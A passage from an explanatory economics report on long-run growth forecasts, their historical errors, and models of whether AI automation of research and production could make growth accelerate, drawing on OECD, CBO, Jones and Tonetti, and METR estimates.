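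The OECD has published two very different projections of growth per person for its members. Guillemette projects about 1.5% a year to 2050. Erste Group's *Population ageing will weigh on economic growth among OECD countries* (2025) reports that the OECD's 2025 *Employment Outlook* projects only 0.6% a year from 2024 to 2060 unless productivity growth improves significantly. Over 36 years, the first rate would raise income per person by about 70% and the second by about 25%. Much of the gap depends on whether the recent weakness of productivity will pass. Guillemette assumes that the causes specific to each country will fade.

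Long-range projections also depend on assumptions about climate change. Guillemette (2025), in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off*, reports that climate change lowers world output in 2100 by almost 9% in the OECD's main scenario and by 36% in a scenario with high damages. The difference is about half a percentage point of growth a year for the rest of the century.

### The official American projections of 2026

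American officials disagree about how fast the economy will grow over the next decade. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that total GDP will grow by 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, or about 1.5% per person. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects 3.0% a year over eleven years. Over eleven years, the White House's rate would produce an economy about 14% larger than CBO's rate would.

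CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth while ageing holds back the labour supply. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, CBO attributes only 0.1 percentage points of annual growth to AI, which would make the economy about 1% larger after ten years. The Trump administration expects more from AI. The journalists Lawder and Cowan report that it has used the prospect of higher productivity to argue for lower interest rates. The OECD's 2025 scenarios make no separate allowance for AI.

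### How earlier projections turned out

A simple way to forecast growth is to assume that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty. The growth rates that Müller and colleagues report for the OECD show how badly this would have worked:

| Period | Forecast from the previous 30 years | Actual growth in GDP per capita | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1960 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.8 points too low |
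| 1961–1990 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 0.9 points too low |
| 1991–2017 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 1.5 points too high |

Professional forecasters use much more information, but they also tend to miss changes in the trend. These are rounded figures for three of CBO's forecasts of total GDP growth:

| Forecast made in | Period | Forecast, % a year | Actual, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1997–2007 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 2001 | 2001–2011 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
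| 2018 | 2018–2024 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In 1997 CBO did not foresee how much computers and the internet would raise productivity. By 2001 it had built the faster growth into its forecast, but the boom ended a few years later and the financial crisis followed. *Hubris in Scorekeeping* (libertylensecon) uses the 2018 forecast to criticise CBO. That forecast was too low even though the period included the pandemic. CBO (2023) lists recessions, oil prices and changes in productivity trends among the main sources of its errors.

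CBO reports that its forecasts of output growth have an average error close to zero, because its overestimates and underestimates have largely offset each other. But its five-year forecasts since the early 1980s have typically missed actual growth by 1.2 percentage points a year (CBO 2013), which leaves the level of GDP about 6% off after five years.

Other governments have been more consistently optimistic. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official forecasts in 33 countries overstated growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. The 2008 crisis explains part of the error, since few forecasters expected it.

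Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, repeatedly predicted after 2010 that productivity growth would return to about 2% a year. Actual growth stayed well below 1% for most of the decade. In November 2025 the Office cut its medium-term forecast to 1%.

Pessimists have made similar mistakes. Gordon's forecast for American income has been too low so far, and American nominal income passed Modis's ceiling within seven years. The most accurate long-range forecasts were cautious and neither extended a boom nor treated a slump as permanent. The additive model of TFP is one example, though it also missed the revival of the late 1990s.

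### What this means for a ceiling a century away

An error of one percentage point a year, common in official forecasts, changes projected income by a factor of 2.7 over a century. Müller and colleagues allow for the fact that errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over time, but their range still runs from a doubling of American income to a thirteenfold increase.

That range is wide enough to include economies with and without a ceiling. Consider four of the growth paths described at the beginning, all of which start with income of 100 and growth of 2% a year:

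| Path | Income after 100 years | Average growth a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 724 | 2.0% | none |
| Logistic | 331 | 1.2% | 400 |
| Linear | 300 | 1.1% | none |
| Damped growth, with β = 2 | 224 | 0.8% | none |

All four averages lie between 0.7% and 2.6%. Even a correct forecast that American growth will average 1.2% over the next hundred years would not show whether income was approaching a ceiling.

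Projections that show income rising steadily to 2100 are not evidence against a ceiling either. The OECD's method rules one out by assuming that technical progress continues at 1% a year, whatever happens to the number of researchers. If that rate instead shrank by 2% of its value every year, the same method would produce a ceiling on labour efficiency about 65% above today's level.

The historical record may also be a poor guide to the coming century. The world's population grew almost without interruption between 1900 and 2017, so the data contain no example of a long worldwide population decline, which would make slower growth more likely than the historical ranges suggest. The data also contain no example of machines doing a large share of research, which would make faster growth more likely.

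## Could AI reverse the decline?

For most of history, world economic growth sped up. By Maddison's estimates, world output grew by about 0.01% a year in the first millennium, 0.2% between 1000 and 1820, and 2.2% between 1820 and 1998. It grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 4.9% a year. The slowdown in rich countries is recent by comparison, and some economists think artificial intelligence (AI) could restore the process that once made growth accelerate.

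### Why growth sped up for so long

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the American economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of having a useful idea, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The second is that better technology feeds more people, so the population grows until incomes are back near subsistence. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the whole infinite series takes only 2,000 years.

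This is growth with a negative damping coefficient in the family of curves that Groth and colleagues described. With a coefficient of −0.5 and initial growth of 2%, growth reaches 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90, and income becomes infinite after 100. The formula must fail before then, but it can fit the data well for a long time.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other after the last ice age. By 1500 the largest, which joined Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His theory predicts this ranking, though the comparison covers very few regions.

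Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman concludes, more modestly, that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He also points out that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

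Most of the observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, where only a fifth should be. This is probably because the ancient figures are educated guesses, which fluctuate less than real economies do. The record also fits a few long eras of steady growth, each much faster than the last, with farming and then industry starting new eras.

The acceleration stopped when women began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change Roodman (2020) describes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. More output no longer led to more people, so it no longer produced more ideas in the same way.

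*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post by the researcher Tom Davidson, explains how one theory can fit both periods. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, which would explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. But if extra output again led to extra researchers, growth could accelerate.

### When machines do the research

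Those researchers could be AI systems. A company can run more copies of an AI system by buying more chips, while a human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. More output would pay for more chips to run more AI researchers, and their ideas would raise output again.

Whether this loop makes growth accelerate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose machines do all the research, a fixed share of output pays for them, and a constant number of people are still needed to make goods. In the standard model, output is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)) in the long run, where A is total factor productivity (TFP) and α is capital's share of income. If research effort is proportional to output, the semi-endogenous equation becomes:

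growth of A = c × A^(1/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, that is, if 1/(1−α) is larger than β. With a capital share α of one third, 1/(1−α) is 1.5. Growth then accelerates if β is 1, but if β is 3, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, it keeps slowing even when machines do all the research.

Automating the production of goods makes acceleration easier because it raises α, capital's share. Once α passes two thirds, the condition for acceleration holds even with β = 3, and if machines make everything, it holds for any β. Cheaper computing would also help, because each dollar would buy more research.

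In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In the simplest model they consider, automating more tasks raises both capital's share of income and the growth rate. But the United States automated a great deal in the twentieth century, and neither the share nor the growth rate rose much. They therefore prefer a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

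### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a software firm has 100 hours of staff time a week, and each job takes five hours of coding and five hours of checking the code with the customer, so the firm finishes ten jobs a week. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up only the coding.

| Speed of writing | Hours per job | Jobs a week if everyone can check | Jobs a week if the writers cannot check |
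|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 | 18 | 10 |
| Instant | 5 | 20 | 10 |

Even if writing became instant, the firm's output would at most double. After that, output could grow only as fast as checking improved. This is Baumol's cost disease applied to tasks instead of industries.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is zero in the example, because every job needs both tasks in fixed amounts. If the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and an unlimited amount of some tasks still yields only limited output.

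Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then stay steady even as automation becomes almost complete. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, income per person eventually grows by 2% a year. People do a shrinking fraction of the tasks, but in the paper's example they still earn about two thirds of all income, because their work is scarce and expensive.

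Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well:

output relative to today = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks and σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of GDP. Automating it perfectly would raise GDP by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and without limit if it is 1.

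These figures are too low for the long run, because the formula leaves the output of all other tasks unchanged. With σ = 0.3, if everyone who now does cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and was equally productive there, output would rise by almost half. It would eventually more than double as firms added capital. But many office workers could not easily become nurses or electricians, so the gain might take decades.

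Computers are the best precedent for AI's effect on growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% a year despite this increase.

### How fast could growth accelerate?

To project the effects of AI, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. They found that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, TFP growth in American business would have been 87% lower from then on. Automation raised growth because it moved tasks from people to machines, which improved at least three percentage points a year faster.

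They then let AI automate both research and production, in two versions of the future:

| | Machines improve as in American business as a whole | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, 2020 | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

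Actual growth since 2020 has been much closer to 2% than to 4.2%, so it has so far fallen short of the fast version. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect a mixture.

The slow version is close to a tipping point. In the long run, income per person in the model grows at the rate:

g = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. With a Φ of 0.95 and a population that grows by 1% a year, growth rises towards 19% a year over centuries. If the population stops growing, the same formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero. Growth would therefore still depend on population if AI only continued the past trend of automation.

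The data cannot show whether Φ is 0.95 or slightly above 1. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If tasks were actually automated at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the advantage of machines over people in American business could shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### From modest to explosive estimates

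Most economists who estimate the effect of AI over the next few years do not model this loop. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated that AI would raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied four numbers: the share of GDP from tasks AI can affect (20%), the share of those tasks in which firms will find it profitable (23%), the resulting saving in labour costs (27%), and labour's share of the value of the work (53.5%).

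MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of two other teams:

| | Tasks AI can affect, share of GDP | Share of those in which firms use it | Rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 0.7% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 3.1% in six years |
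| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

The tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel comes mainly from their different views of how much work AI will affect. All these estimates describe a rise in the level of productivity, so the extra growth ends once firms use AI wherever it is profitable, unless AI keeps improving.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also include the extra capital that firms install. In their three scenarios, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, and in the extreme scenario GDP is growing by 15% a year by then. The study, published by the AI company Anthropic, gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Faster research contributes little by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas accumulate slowly.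 The economists call this small contribution a probable lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out progress in robotics.

Those two omissions are central to the explosive forecasts. Davidson examined them in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the research funder Open Philanthropy that discusses world growth of 20–30% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a roughly even chance of widespread automation followed by growth about ten times today's rate by 2100. They reviewed a dozen arguments on both sides and found that many of the objections lacked numbers. For example, critics say physical limits would slow growth but seldom calculate how soon.

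The modest and explosive forecasts differ mainly over whether people will still have to do any essential tasks. Coey (2026) also traces the disagreement to such bottlenecks in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. If machines eventually do everything, including physical work and research, output can pay for more workers of every kind, who raise output further, and the old feedback returns. If people still do even 5% of tasks, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

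An explosion in growth could end the slowdown, but it would also bring physical limits closer. If output grew by 30% a year and energy use per dollar of output stayed the same, after about 35 years the world would use more power than the Earth receives in sunlight. At Murphy's rate of 2.3% a year, this would take four centuries.

Few forecasters expect anything so dramatic soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, above the 1.7–2.0% typical of official and private forecasts.

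### What AI has done to output so far

American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but AI probably explains little of the improvement. The Federal Reserve staff study *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far and that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

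Output per hour rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2025. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimates that AI may have added only about half a percentage point in total since 2019, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). He still expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov calculates that American TFP has been falling in 2026.

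AI has had a larger effect on spending. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports an estimate by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. GDP includes a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not the centre later raises productivity. Such investment can raise growth only while it keeps increasing, unless the data centres raise productivity elsewhere in the economy.

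In software, the industry where AI has gone furthest, the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it to customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers who had not. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%, and adding agents that work alone brought the total gain to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only about 50% and releases by 30%, as MIT Sloan reports.

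In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use did not. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. This supports the view that human tasks limit the gains from AI, at least with current tools and ways of working. The elasticity could rise if firms reorganise around AI, as they did around electricity over several decades.

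### Is research speeding up?

The loop depends on AI speeding up research, and the clearest evidence comes from research on AI itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

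The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

AI's share of the speed-up is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of it if one counts the extra computers Anthropic bought for experiments. In his formula, progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling the labour alone, whether human or artificial, would speed up progress by only 46%.

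Research on AI has bottlenecks of its own. In July, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced. If coding is a poor substitute for their other work, they must have coded at least 23 times faster to produce that much, but would have been only 2.75 times as productive overall.

These findings suggest that AI is helping to make better AI, which is one part of the loop. But they measure test scores and code, which are inputs to the economy. For growth to accelerate, better AI must also raise output elsewhere by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

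AI has also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Carollo and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. Such results show that AI can produce ideas that the best human experts had not found, an ability the research loop requires. But a proof adds almost nothing to GDP by itself, and mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. A new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it.

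### A higher level, a larger increment or a higher rate?

If AI raises productivity a great deal, the effect could take several forms. Suppose income is 100 and has been rising by 1.5 a year when AI arrives.

| Effect of AI | Income after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Growth rate after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 130 | 175 | 1.2% |
| Adds 10 to the level over ten years | 125 | 140 | 185 | 1.1% |
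| Raises the yearly increment to 2.5 for good | 125 | 150 | 225 | 1.7% |
| Raises growth to 2.5% a year for good | 128 | 164 | 344 | 2.5% |
| Starts an acceleration from 2.5% a year | 131 | 178 | 711 | 3.3% |

In the second row, growth starts declining again after a ten-year boom, much as it did after the computer boom that began in 1995. A larger increment would resemble the break of the 1930s, after which growth began to slow again. Growth stops declining only in the last two rows. The final row uses a damping coefficient of −0.5, so income would become infinite after 80 years if nothing intervened.

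After ten years, the four paths with AI are within 5% of each other. The yearly growth rate of American TFP typically differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points, so it takes about nine years of data to show that average growth has risen by even one point. It would take longer to find out whether the rise will last.

Data on how firms use AI could help answer the question sooner. If AI gives a one-time gain, productivity growth should fade in industries where almost every firm already uses it. If productivity growth continues in those industries, AI is either still improving or producing new ideas. Economists could then check whether income rises by the same amount each year, which would indicate a larger fixed increment, or by amounts that grow along with income, which would indicate a higher growth rate. Growth would be accelerating only if the growth rate itself rose from one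 decade to the next.

Even that would not show how the acceleration ends. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people. Capital's share of income eventually rises to 100% if machines do everything, but falls towards zero if some tasks always need people, because those tasks then absorb almost all spending.
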